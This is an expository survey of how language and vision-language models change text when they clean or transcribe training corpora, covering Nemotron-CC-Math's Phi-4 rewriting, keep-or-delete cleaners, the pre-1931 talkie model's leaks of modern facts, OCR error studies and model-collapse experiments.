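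That worked because the old program's errors looked like errors, whereas many of a VLM's errors look like normal text. If Qwen2.5-VL had changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac", as Gemini did in the DAISY test, the transcript would have given Qwen2.5 no sign of the error. If Qwen2.5-VL had correctly copied "denturist", Qwen2.5 might have changed it to "dentist". An odd word in a VLM's transcript is often one that the VLM copied faithfully even though its language prior favored something else. A second model that looks for odd words can therefore undo correct copying and miss the fluent errors. No one outside Alibaba knows how often this happened to Qwen3's PDFs.

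### How NVIDIA cleaned 230 million math pages

Web pages don't need OCR, but extraction tools often damage their mathematics. Sites store equations in many formats, and a tool may drop an equation if it doesn't recognize the format. In OpenWebMath, an earlier dataset, a physics problem about an ice box is missing the temperature after the words "canned beverages at".

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA recovered such equations. The team collected page addresses from existing math datasets and fetched the original HTML of 229.5 million pages from Common Crawl. Lynx, a text-only web browser, laid out each page as plain text, which preserved equations and the indentation of code. Phi-4, a Microsoft language model with 14 billion parameters, then cleaned the text and converted all mathematical notation to LaTeX.

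After the cleaning, a classifier graded each page for mathematical reasoning, and the team removed near-duplicates and pages that closely resembled benchmark questions. The resulting dataset contains 133 billion tokens from 101 million pages. The pages with the top two grades make up 52 billion of those tokens.

The prompt given to Phi-4 has nine rules. Some protect the source text by requiring the model to keep all mathematical content and not to answer questions on the page. But under the seventh rule, the model must also fix typos, grammar and unclear phrasing, and rewrite sentences "when necessary to improve clarity, coherence, and flow", while preserving meaning and style. The eighth rule requires "publication-ready text". The paper's main text mentions the typo corrections, but the instruction to rewrite sentences appears only in the appendix.

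Another rule lets the model make minimal changes to get broken code to run. This could cause problems with pages from forums and question-and-answer sites, the dataset's most common sources. If someone posts a program and asks why it fails, and the model fixes the program, the question will be about a bug that is no longer there. The model could similarly correct a student's wrong algebra on mathhelpforum.com, which supplies 8 percent of the pages.

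### What changed on two of the pages

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report no error rate for the cleaning and no count of changed words. They do print samples, including a programmer's blog post about multiplying matrices and the physics chapter with the ice box. Comparing the Lynx text with Phi-4's version turns up these changes, among others:

| Lynx text | Phi-4's version |
|---|---|
| "why the solution I pasted down below is smart" | "why the solution provided is smart" |
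| "If it is of your interest, I would recommend you take a few minutes" | "If you are interested, consider" |
| "an algo problem beating 99.9% submission" | "an Algorithm Problem" |
| "1 g of water melts in one second" | "1 g of water evaporates in one second" |

The first two changes replace the blogger's slightly unusual English with standard English. The third removes the post title's factual claim that the solution beat 99.9 percent of submissions.

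The last change corrects a factual error. The physics problem is about a pan of boiling water, so "evaporates" is right and the textbook was wrong. A spelling or grammar check would have missed the error because the original sentence is grammatical. Phi-4 used knowledge of physics to correct it. The corrected page is better for a student, and probably for a language model too. But a model that is allowed to correct facts will sometimes make a true sentence false, and two samples are too few to show how often.

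The samples also show why NVIDIA wanted a model for this job. The cleaned version of the ice-box problem has its temperatures, formulas and answers back, and at least on this page, that matters more than two or three reworded sentences.

### Benchmark gains

To compare datasets, NVIDIA took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and continued its training. Math data made up 30 percent of the new mix, and only the choice of math dataset changed between runs. These are the results after 300 billion more tokens:

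| Benchmark | Task | OpenWebMath | MegaMath-Web | FineMath-3+ | Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 34.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 76.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 65.2 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 52.2 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| MBPP+ | MBPP with stricter tests | 37.6 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 43.5 |

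The gain on MATH is large. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens with the higher-graded pages, the new dataset also beat the next-best dataset on MATH by 4.8 points. It differs from FineMath by less than a point on GSM8K and MMLU.

The paper's largest headline gain, 14.3 points on MBPP+, is less convincing because it comes from a comparison with the FineMath model, which scored oddly low on that test. On the ordinary version of MBPP, the FineMath model did better than NVIDIA's. Compared with MegaMath-Web, the gain on MBPP+ was 4.6 points.

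These runs compare whole pipelines, so they can't show how much of the gain on MATH came from recovering equations and how much from Phi-4's edits. NVIDIA doesn't report a run on the Lynx text with the menus and advertisements deleted but nothing rewritten, which would have been a useful control.

In another Nemotron-CC-Math experiment, the team had four models clean the same 7 million pages and trained a model on each version. MATH scores ranged from 36.6 for text cleaned by DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the four, to 40.6 for text cleaned by Phi-4. That 4-point spread is nearly as large as the dataset's 4.8-point lead over its closest rival. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues conclude that a small model is good enough to remove clutter. But if the cleaners had only removed clutter, the choice between them should have mattered less. Phi-4 may have been better at keeping the right parts of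 each page, or the trained model may have learned something from Phi-4's corrections and wording. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

### Models that can only keep or delete

A developer can also restrict what the cleaning model is able to write. The tightest restriction is in the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's web extractor, MinerU-HTML, described in *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Software first splits a page into blocks, such as paragraphs, lists and tables. A model with 0.6 billion parameters then labels each block "main" or "other". The software lets the model generate only those two words and writes the rest of the output format itself. It then copies the "main" blocks from the original page.

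With n blocks, the model can produce at most 2ⁿ results, each containing only text from the page, but it can still leave out something important. To save computation, the software may show the model only the first 200 characters of a long paragraph. The software also groups pages built from the same template, has the model label one of them, and turns its decisions into rules for the others, so only about 0.4 percent of Common Crawl's pages need the model. If a box holds an advertisement on the labeled page but a correction notice on another, the rule would delete both.

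*Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ProX, a system that gives the model more freedom. A small model writes a short program for each document, and software runs it. The program can delete the document, delete lines, or leave the text unchanged. It can also call a function named "normalize", which replaces one string with another. Zhou and colleagues intend it for noisy patterns such as stray links, but it accepts any replacement, so ProX isn't strictly a keep-or-delete system.

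In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that can delete lines or strings but can't insert or replace text, so it leaves spelling mistakes in place. To make the training data, they had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite about 5 million documents, used software to find the smallest set of edits that turned each original into its rewrite, and kept only the deletions.

This invented passage from the ferry company's website shows what each design permits:

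> Home | Timetables | Contact
>
> The ferry recieved 412 passengers in June.
>
> Inspectors said the new ramp was not safe.

All of the designs should remove the first line. They differ in the worst mistake they could make with the rest.

| Design | What the model can write | A possible bad result |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | "Main" or "other" for each block | The sentence about the ramp disappears |
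| RefineX | Instructions to delete lines or strings | "Inspectors said the new ramp was safe." |
| ProX | Instructions to delete lines or replace strings | "The ferry recieved 421 passengers in June." |
| Free rewriting (Phi-4, Qwen2.5) | Any text at all | "Inspectors closed the new ramp after a passenger fell." |

For a page with three blocks, MinerU-HTML has only eight possible outputs. RefineX can reverse the meaning of a sentence by deleting "not", but this is unlikely because Bi and colleagues left very short deletions out of the training data. Of the three methods, only free rewriting could add a detail such as the passenger who fell.

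### How many words free rewriting adds

Bi and colleagues also counted the words in the cleaned text that did not appear in the original. They sorted web documents into five quality groups and sampled 100,000 from each.

| Method | New words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Free rewriting | 5.5 to 19.3, depending on the group |
| ProX | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| RefineX | 0 |

The prompt for free rewriting told the model to make only deletions, but the model added new words. It added the fewest to the lowest-quality documents. The rate of new words was highest in the second-best group, which presumably needed less editing.

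Free rewriting added between one new word in 135 and one in 40, assuming about 750 words per 1,000 tokens. This is far more than Marker changed in the DAISY test, but the comparison is rough because the documents differ and a corrected typo counts as a new word in the RefineX study. The count also excludes some changes, such as a replacement word that already occurs elsewhere in the document.

These figures are the closest available evidence on Qwen3's second step. The rewriting model belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and some of the paper's authors work at Alibaba. At 15 new words per 1,000 tokens, two trillion tokens of refined PDF text would contain 30 billion words that were not in the transcripts. The real number could be much lower if Alibaba used a stricter prompt or filtered the results. It could also be higher, since the three sentences don't mention that the model was supposed to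 avoid rewriting.

Cleaning text with a restricted model still seems to help. Bi and colleagues trained 750-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The average score on ten benchmarks was 41.6 with raw web text, 42.4 after cleaning with ProX and 42.9 with RefineX. When Ma and colleagues trained on 62 billion tokens of text from MinerU-HTML, the average score on 13 benchmarks was 50.8, against 49.7 for the same web snapshots processed with Trafilatura, a rule-based extractor. The gains are small, and neither group trained a model on freely rewritten text, which might have led to higher scores.

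Keep-or-delete methods need existing text, so they can't transcribe a scan. But they could replace the second step for PDFs, because the VLM has already produced a transcript by then. If Alibaba had limited Qwen2.5 to deletions, the model would have removed repeated headers and left "denturist" unchanged.

They also can't put equations into a uniform notation by themselves. But if a page stores its equations as text, a language model may not need to rewrite them. On a benchmark built by Ma and colleagues, the formulas MinerU-HTML extracted were 94 percent similar to the correct versions, compared with 61 percent for Trafilatura. MinerU-HTML achieves this by choosing the right blocks and then converting them to Markdown in a separate step.

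Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative took a more cautious approach to nearly a million scanned library books. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) chose not to correct individual OCR mistakes because they prioritized the provenance of the source. Their software removes page numbers and running headers and rejoins hyphenated words, but it only labels most other problems. It scores each paragraph by how well a small language model predicts its text, so users can find paragraphs that may be garbled and decide what to do with them. Developers who want clean text still have to do the cleaning, but they can compare the result with the unmodified OCR, which remains available in the older release.

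### The line between refining and rephrasing

Some developers reword documents on purpose and disclose it. NVIDIA describes using Qwen3-30B-A3B for "synthetic rephrasing" of web pages in Nemotron-CC-v2, its general web dataset. The Chinese company Moonshot rephrased some of the training text for its Kimi K2 model and presented the result as synthetic data.

A cleaning model that rewrites freely can produce the same text as a rephrasing model. They differ only in their instructions, and some datasets fall between cleaning and rephrasing. The NVIDIA paper includes the version of the matrix blog post from MegaMath-Pro, a rival dataset. This version condenses the post and adds a list of "Key Takeaways" and a final multiple-choice question with its answer, none of which the blogger wrote. The paper's comparison table still lists MegaMath-Pro's source as Common Crawl, as it does for NVIDIA's own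 dataset and for datasets that no model rewrote.

Developers also disagree about whether text cleaned by a model is synthetic. Alibaba describes the refined PDF text separately from the trillions of tokens that other Qwen models "synthesize". Stanford CRFM quotes the PDF step in its entry on synthetic data. It credits Alibaba with four synthetic sources, but the quotations name five models, so it isn't clear whether the PDFs count as one of the four. NVIDIA has classified the same text both ways. Its model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model from December 2025, lists both parts of Nemotron-CC-Math under synthetic datasets and names Phi-4 as the model that generated them.

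There is a good case for counting refined text as human. Each refined page replaces one source page, and the author still chose its subject, its facts and the order of its argument. Rephrasing can turn one page into ten, or into a dialogue or a quiz, which adds tokens without adding human knowledge. Anyone who wants to know how much human writing went into a model needs to count refined and rephrased text separately. And if a single corrected typo made a document synthetic, almost every corpus that a model has edited would be labeled synthetic, and readers would learn very little from the label.

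The comparison with copy editing is imperfect because an author can usually see and reject a copy editor's changes, but the blogger never got to approve Phi-4's version. The case also depends on the edits being small. NVIDIA's prompt doesn't limit how many sentences Phi-4 may rewrite, and Alibaba hasn't published its prompt.

Developers could settle much of this by measuring what the cleaner changes. Unlike a VLM, a text-only cleaner starts from text the developer already has, so ordinary software can compare each document before and after cleaning and count the new words. The blog post's invented quiz would show up clearly in that count. Bi and colleagues did this kind of count for half a million documents, but Alibaba and NVIDIA published no equivalent for Qwen3's PDFs or Nemotron-CC-Math.

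## Talkie: keeping modern facts out of pre-1931 text

Ordinary software can compare a cleaned document with its source text, but a scanned book has no earlier digital text to compare with. If the book is old enough, its date offers another check. A book printed in 1926 couldn't have mentioned the United Nations, so any sentence about it in the transcript didn't come from the original page.

A language model trained only on text from before a cutoff date is therefore a sensitive test of ingestion. If the model correctly answers a question about later events, and the answer is too specific to be a guess, then later information got into its training data. Most corpora can't be tested this way. For example, FinePDFs is a collection of modern documents, so the paragraphs that RolmOCR invented for it can't be identified by their dates.

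*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind, released that April. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. The team wants to test how well such a model anticipates later events, and whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program from a few examples. Modern text left in the training data could spoil either experiment.

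### What poor OCR costs

Every document in talkie's corpus began on paper, and conventional OCR systems often transcribe old print badly. One transcript of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City" and stray carets in or beside several other words.

To measure the damage, Levine and colleagues trained language models on different versions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results of 63 evaluations. Raw OCR text had 30 percent of the "learning efficiency" of human transcriptions. Cleaning it with regular expressions (search patterns used to delete or replace matching strings) raised that to 68 percent. Such patterns can delete a caret but usually can't recover the letter it replaced.

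The announcement describes the 30 percent as performance for a given amount of compute but gives no formula. The figure may compare the compute needed to reach the same score. In that case, a model trained on raw OCR text would need about 3.3 times as much compute as one trained on human transcriptions, and a model trained on cleaned OCR text about 1.5 times as much. The figure is unlikely to be a simple ratio of test scores. If the model trained on human transcriptions answered half of a set of four-choice questions correctly, 30 percent of that would be 15 percent, which is worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

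On either reading, this effect is much larger than the one Hugging Face found when it filtered FinePDFs for extraction quality, which barely changed benchmark scores. The results are compatible because most of the text that filter discarded was probably readable, while all the machine-transcribed text in the talkie experiment came from conventional OCR of old print.

Talkie does worse on standard tests than its "modern twin", a model with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web pages. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from OCR errors and differences in subject matter, but they do not separate the two effects.

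### Modern facts from a modern transcriber

The team found that systems based on vision-language models (VLMs) transcribed the pages more accurately but also tended to insert modern facts into the corpus.

The language-prior explanation from the FaithC4 section predicts this. Suppose a biographical dictionary from 1926 has a smudged entry that begins "Roosevelt, Franklin D., lawyer, formerly Assistant Secretary of the". The modern web usually mentions Roosevelt's presidency alongside his name. If the smudged text is hard to read, a VLM trained on the modern web might write "32nd President of the United States", even though the dictionary was published seven years before he took office.

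Levine and colleagues don't report how often these insertions occur, name the VLMs, or print an example. They also report no learning efficiency for VLM-transcribed text. We therefore know roughly how much learning efficiency is lost with conventional OCR, but not how many modern facts a team would let in by using VLMs instead, or how much better the resulting model would be.

Even a careful count of modern facts would understate how much text was invented. If the VLM completed the smudged entry with "Treasury" instead of "Navy", the entry would be just as false but would contain nothing out of place in 1926.

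### Leaks from misdated documents

Talkie can answer some questions about events after 1930, and its developers attribute this to how they selected documents, not to OCR. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. The released model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

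Later text can get into an old corpus without any transcription error. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. The talkie team filtered whole documents with a classifier based on n-grams, or short runs of consecutive words. Such a filter should catch a book written in 1950. A single modern footnote or a sentence inserted by a VLM would be harder to catch, because it would contribute very few of the n-grams in a 400-page book.

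In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks to particular volumes. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. It correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and one of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. For some series, the catalog gave the year of the first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

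About 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard's Institutional Books. According to Lowry-Duda and colleagues, talkie also used that collection's text and metadata, so the same dating problem may explain some of talkie's leaks. Luo and colleagues haven't traced a third leak, a correct answer about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

A correct answer about 1936 shows that later information got into the training data, but not whether a librarian, an editor or a VLM put it there. Finding out requires locating the sentence that contains the information and comparing it with the scanned page. Outsiders couldn't do this when talkie came out, because the team had published the model's weights but not its training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped the team would release the data later.

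### How much talkie knows about the future

One way to look for leaks is to measure how improbable a model considers descriptions of real events. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln(p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one English letter. A higher value means the text was harder for the model to predict. Levine and colleagues ran this test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* history feature. Talkie's values rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

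Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with events from Wikipedia timelines. The version of talkie without chat training averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the decades. But a few leaked facts would barely change an average over hundreds of events, so the team also asked direct questions.

Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the answers by two rules. Under the strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and add correct information that wasn't in the question. Under the relaxed rule, it only had to add the correct information.

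| Model | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: relaxed | Later events: strict | Later events: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, no chat training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, no chat training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat dataset | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The test included 1,025 events from after 1930, so talkie's relaxed scores correspond to about three events without chat training and nine with it. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the question already describes what happened. The scores could also understate the leakage, because talkie failed to answer most questions about events before its cutoff too, and a model can be trained on a leaked fact without being able to repeat it. Answers also vary between runs. In an earlier run, the chat version correctly dated the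 start of the New Deal to 1933, but its strict score in the table is zero.

Chat training may have introduced modern knowledge, because the talkie team used Anthropic's Claude models to judge answers and to hold practice conversations with talkie. But chat training also made talkie much better at answering questions about the period it was supposed to know, and that improvement alone could explain the increase from three later events to nine.

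Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of this stage by restricting vocabulary. A modern model could help prepare the training answers, but software rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the old source passage nor on a short list of function words such as "the". It allowed small differences, such as a rejoined hyphenated word. Like the keep-or-delete cleaners, this method limits what a model can add without relying on the model's judgment. It needs an existing source text, so it can't be used for transcribing scans.

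### A transcriber that expects old text

The talkie team's solution, still in development in April 2026, is a "vintage" OCR system that it intended to use to transcribe the whole corpus again. The team planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 that summer. It estimated that it could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

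The announcement doesn't explain how the OCR system works. An obvious approach would be to train its language component only on old text. This would change P(text) in the formula, making words and facts from after 1930 very unlikely.

Some evidence suggests that a prior of this kind would work as intended. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces small Polish language models, the largest with 349 million parameters, trained from scratch on text from before 1918. Given a passage in period spelling, these models kept the spelling, while modern Polish models only partly kept it. The 349-million-parameter model also predicted period vocabulary better than the modern models did, and later vocabulary worse. These models continue text rather than read images, but an OCR system with the same preferences should be less likely to modernize a page.

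An open VLM specialized in historical documents already exists. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on pages from 155 historical collections, which together contain 99,491 pages spanning 22 centuries. On printed pages, its output was 82.3 percent similar to the correct text, measured by character edits and averaged over many languages. That was 1.4 points better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs much more to run. But the team started from a modern VLM, and training on old pages doesn't erase what a model learned from modern text. The similarity score also doesn't distinguish modern facts from other errors.

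A system with a purely historical prior could still replace a rare surname with a common one or guess at a smudged word, but its mistakes would suit the period and so be harder to notice. Modern facts are the most visible sign that a model has invented text. Without them, measuring how often the system does so would require comparing its output with the source pages, as researchers have done for archives in Uruguay and editions of Ancient Greek.

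### Low error rates in a Uruguayan archive

Gardella and colleagues also measured errors character by character in Uruguay's dictatorship-era archive, where VLMs sometimes invented names. They used a public sample of the archive, which holds more than 3 million pages. Because the archive is sensitive, they tested only open models that they could run without sending pages to an outside service.

The table shows character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but counts characters instead of words.

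| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | VLM | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | VLM | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Surya | VLM | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | VLM | 6.2% | 22.5% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Gardella and colleagues conclude that VLMs consistently beat traditional OCR. The medians mostly support them, but the means don't. DocTR had a lower mean character error rate than 9 of the 14 VLM setups, including the one with the best median. (Most VLMs still did better on whole words, probably because docTR's errors were small ones spread over many words.)

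The means are high because on some pages a VLM skipped large passages or got stuck in a loop, often after a long row of dots. These failures at least show up in the error rate.

Replaced names barely affect the error rate. When a VLM changed a name, it usually substituted another of the same type, such as a different country.

A date check wouldn't help here, because a report from 1975 could mention either country. A developer can't use the study or the talkie announcement to estimate how often to expect such errors.

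### Wrong but real words in Ancient Greek

Karamolegkou and colleagues did count one kind of fluent error. Besides using the pages with altered letters described earlier, they tested five VLMs and two traditional systems, Tesseract and Kraken, on real scans of 90 pages from 30 editions of Ancient Greek texts printed between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. Kraken had an advantage because its developers had trained it on similar scholarly editions.

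The last column shows how often a misread word came out as another real Greek word. It excludes words that differed only in accents.

| System | Median character error rate | Median word error rate | Lines copied exactly | Misread words that became other real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (traditional) | 4.1% | 11.7% | 53.4% | 17.1% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 7.5% | 23.7% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
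| LightOnOCR | 4.1% | 17.8% | 27.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 22.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| olmOCR-2 | 6.4% | 26.3% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 26.2% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 34.0% | 6.2% | 24.7% |

Kraken and LightOnOCR had the same median character error rate, but Kraken copied almost twice as many lines exactly. Tesseract and olmOCR-2 also had similar error rates, but olmOCR-2 was more likely to turn a misread word into a different real word.

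Of the 17,232 words on the pages, olmOCR-2 replaced about 365, or one in 47, with other real words, compared with about 150 for Tesseract and 38 for Kraken. The study counted a word as real only if it appeared in its own collection of Greek editions, so the true numbers are probably higher. A spelling check would miss these errors, although a reader of Greek might notice that some sentences no longer make sense.

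This rate is far worse than any in the English tests, and it would be wrong to apply it to talkie's corpus. Ancient Greek is rare in training data, and its dense accents are hard to read. Accents accounted for 37 to 57 percent of the VLMs' errors.

Kraken's results are more encouraging for projects like talkie. Kraken is a traditional OCR system, and when trained on the right kind of page, it had the lowest word error rate in the study and never got stuck repeating a word. This suggests that developers don't always have to choose between the garbled output of an old OCR program and the made-up text of a modern VLM. But someone has to transcribe enough pages by hand to train such a system, and one trained on Greek editions won't read English newspapers. Talkie's sources vary so much in layout and typeface that one system might not be enough.

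### Correcting old OCR without the page

Retranscribing millions of books is expensive, so some projects have a language model correct the existing OCR text instead. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-VL-8B transcripts from seven transcription systems, without the images, along with three examples of good corrections. The model significantly improved the Greek transcripts from four systems, with the largest gain for Tesseract, whose median character error rate fell by 0.9 points. It made the Arabic transcripts from six systems significantly worse.

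Correction of this kind helped produce one of the largest open collections of historical text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-trillion-token dataset from the French company Pleias. About 877 billion tokens come from its collection of old books and newspapers.

The team built two tools to find OCR errors. OCRoscope runs a language detector on every run of seven words and counts the runs that the detector doesn't identify as the document's language. In a badly scanned French newspaper from 1793, 41 percent of the runs failed this test. The second tool, OCRerrcr, is slower and marks individual words that look wrong, such as "irom" for "from". Neither tool compares the text with the page, so both would miss fluent text that the page doesn't contain.

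A third tool, OCRonos, makes the corrections using a modern language model based on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Langlais and colleagues write that it is generally faithful and rarely changes correct words, but they warn that on badly damaged text it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool" instead of a strict corrector.

That matters for anyone who wants to build another talkie. Langlais and colleagues present the collection as suitable for historical language models because each document's metadata includes the year of its creation. That year is the original document's, so if OCRonos reconstructed a ruined paragraph in the 1793 newspaper, the paragraph would still be dated 1793, even though a model trained on modern text chose some of its words. The metadata fields the paper describes also cover the license, language and collection, but not whether OCRonos corrected the document.

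Institutional Books avoids this problem by leaving OCR mistakes in place. Its enriched version does standardize how characters are stored. For example, an "é" can be stored as one code or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the software converts both to the same form without changing how the text looks. Developers who want cleaner text can leave out the worst of it. Luo and colleagues used only volumes with OCR quality scores above 92 and dropped paragraphs shorter than 100 characters. This left them less text to train on, but filtering can't add modern facts to the text that remains.

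## Model-collapse experiments and partly rewritten corpora

A transcriber that changes "denturist" to "dentist" does a little damage, but the larger worry is that the damage could compound. A language model trained on the changed text becomes more likely to predict "dentist", and if developers build the next transcriber on that model, it could change more words. Researchers have studied loops like this since 2023 under the name model collapse, mostly with models that compose whole passages instead of copying pages.

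### The 2024 result

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which tested what happens when each model learns from text that the previous model wrote. The paper calls each round of training and writing a generation.

One model-collapse experiment started with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the collection. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which was used to train the next generation of the model.

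The team measured the damage with perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125M scored 115 on WikiText-2 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations saw no real text, performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either the size of the loss or the scores themselves. In *Position*, a critique of the field, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as leveling off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the real text, the loss was minor.

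The printed samples look worse than these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real text continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Shumailov and colleagues also measured how probable the later generations' text was under the original model. More and more of it consisted of passages to which the original model assigned high probability, so variety had narrowed. But the later generations also produced some passages that the original model would never have produced. Similar changes can happen during ingestion, when a model drops a rare word from a document or adds an invented paragraph.

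Rare events are the most likely to be lost because a finite sample can miss them. If a word makes up one in a million tokens and a model writes a million tokens, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. In the paper's simplest theory, a model that learns only from a sample without the word gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

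### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The loop can also be worked out exactly for a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Take a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², draw M numbers from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, and repeat. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, x̄:

s² = (1/M) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)²

This comes out slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The size of the shortfall follows from rewriting the sum:

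Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² = Σ (xⱼ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

On average, Σ (xⱼ − μ)² equals Mσ². The mean of M independent numbers has a variance of σ²/M, so M(x̄ − μ)² averages σ². The whole sum therefore averages (M − 1)σ², and dividing by M gives the expected variance of the new Gaussian:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/M) σ²

With M samples per generation, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M, so after n generations it is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ times the original. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance halves after 69 generations. With a million samples, it halves after about 693,000 generations.

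Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem and prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances. Its average is 1, but one generation with each factor leaves only 0.75 of the variance. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in nearly every other run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should therefore be defined by what happens in a single run, since nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average the results.

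The theorem assumes that every generation trains only on the latest model's output. (The journal first printed the wrong symbols for this condition, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right.)

### What changes if real data stays

The most important reply challenged that assumption. New synthetic text normally joins the older human text instead of replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or joined it.

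Error on the original stories rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic data was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

The team also varied the sampling temperature. Error under replacement rose faster at 0.3 than at 1.0, presumably because a low temperature discards unlikely wording. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the narrowing they saw may come from this search method rather than from repeated training.

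Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the real data follow y = x·w* + ε, where x is a list of d inputs, w* is the true rule and ε is random noise with variance σ². Each generation fits a rule to T examples, then labels the same inputs with that rule plus fresh noise. Under replacement, the expected error after n generations is:

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Each generation adds its own noise to the noise it inherited. Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error is instead:

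E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

By generation i, the newest data make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the fitted rule by only 1/i as much. The squared shift scales as 1/i², and the sum of these terms over all generations never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

This table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle column covers an in-between case where the data grow each time but all come from the latest model.

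| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

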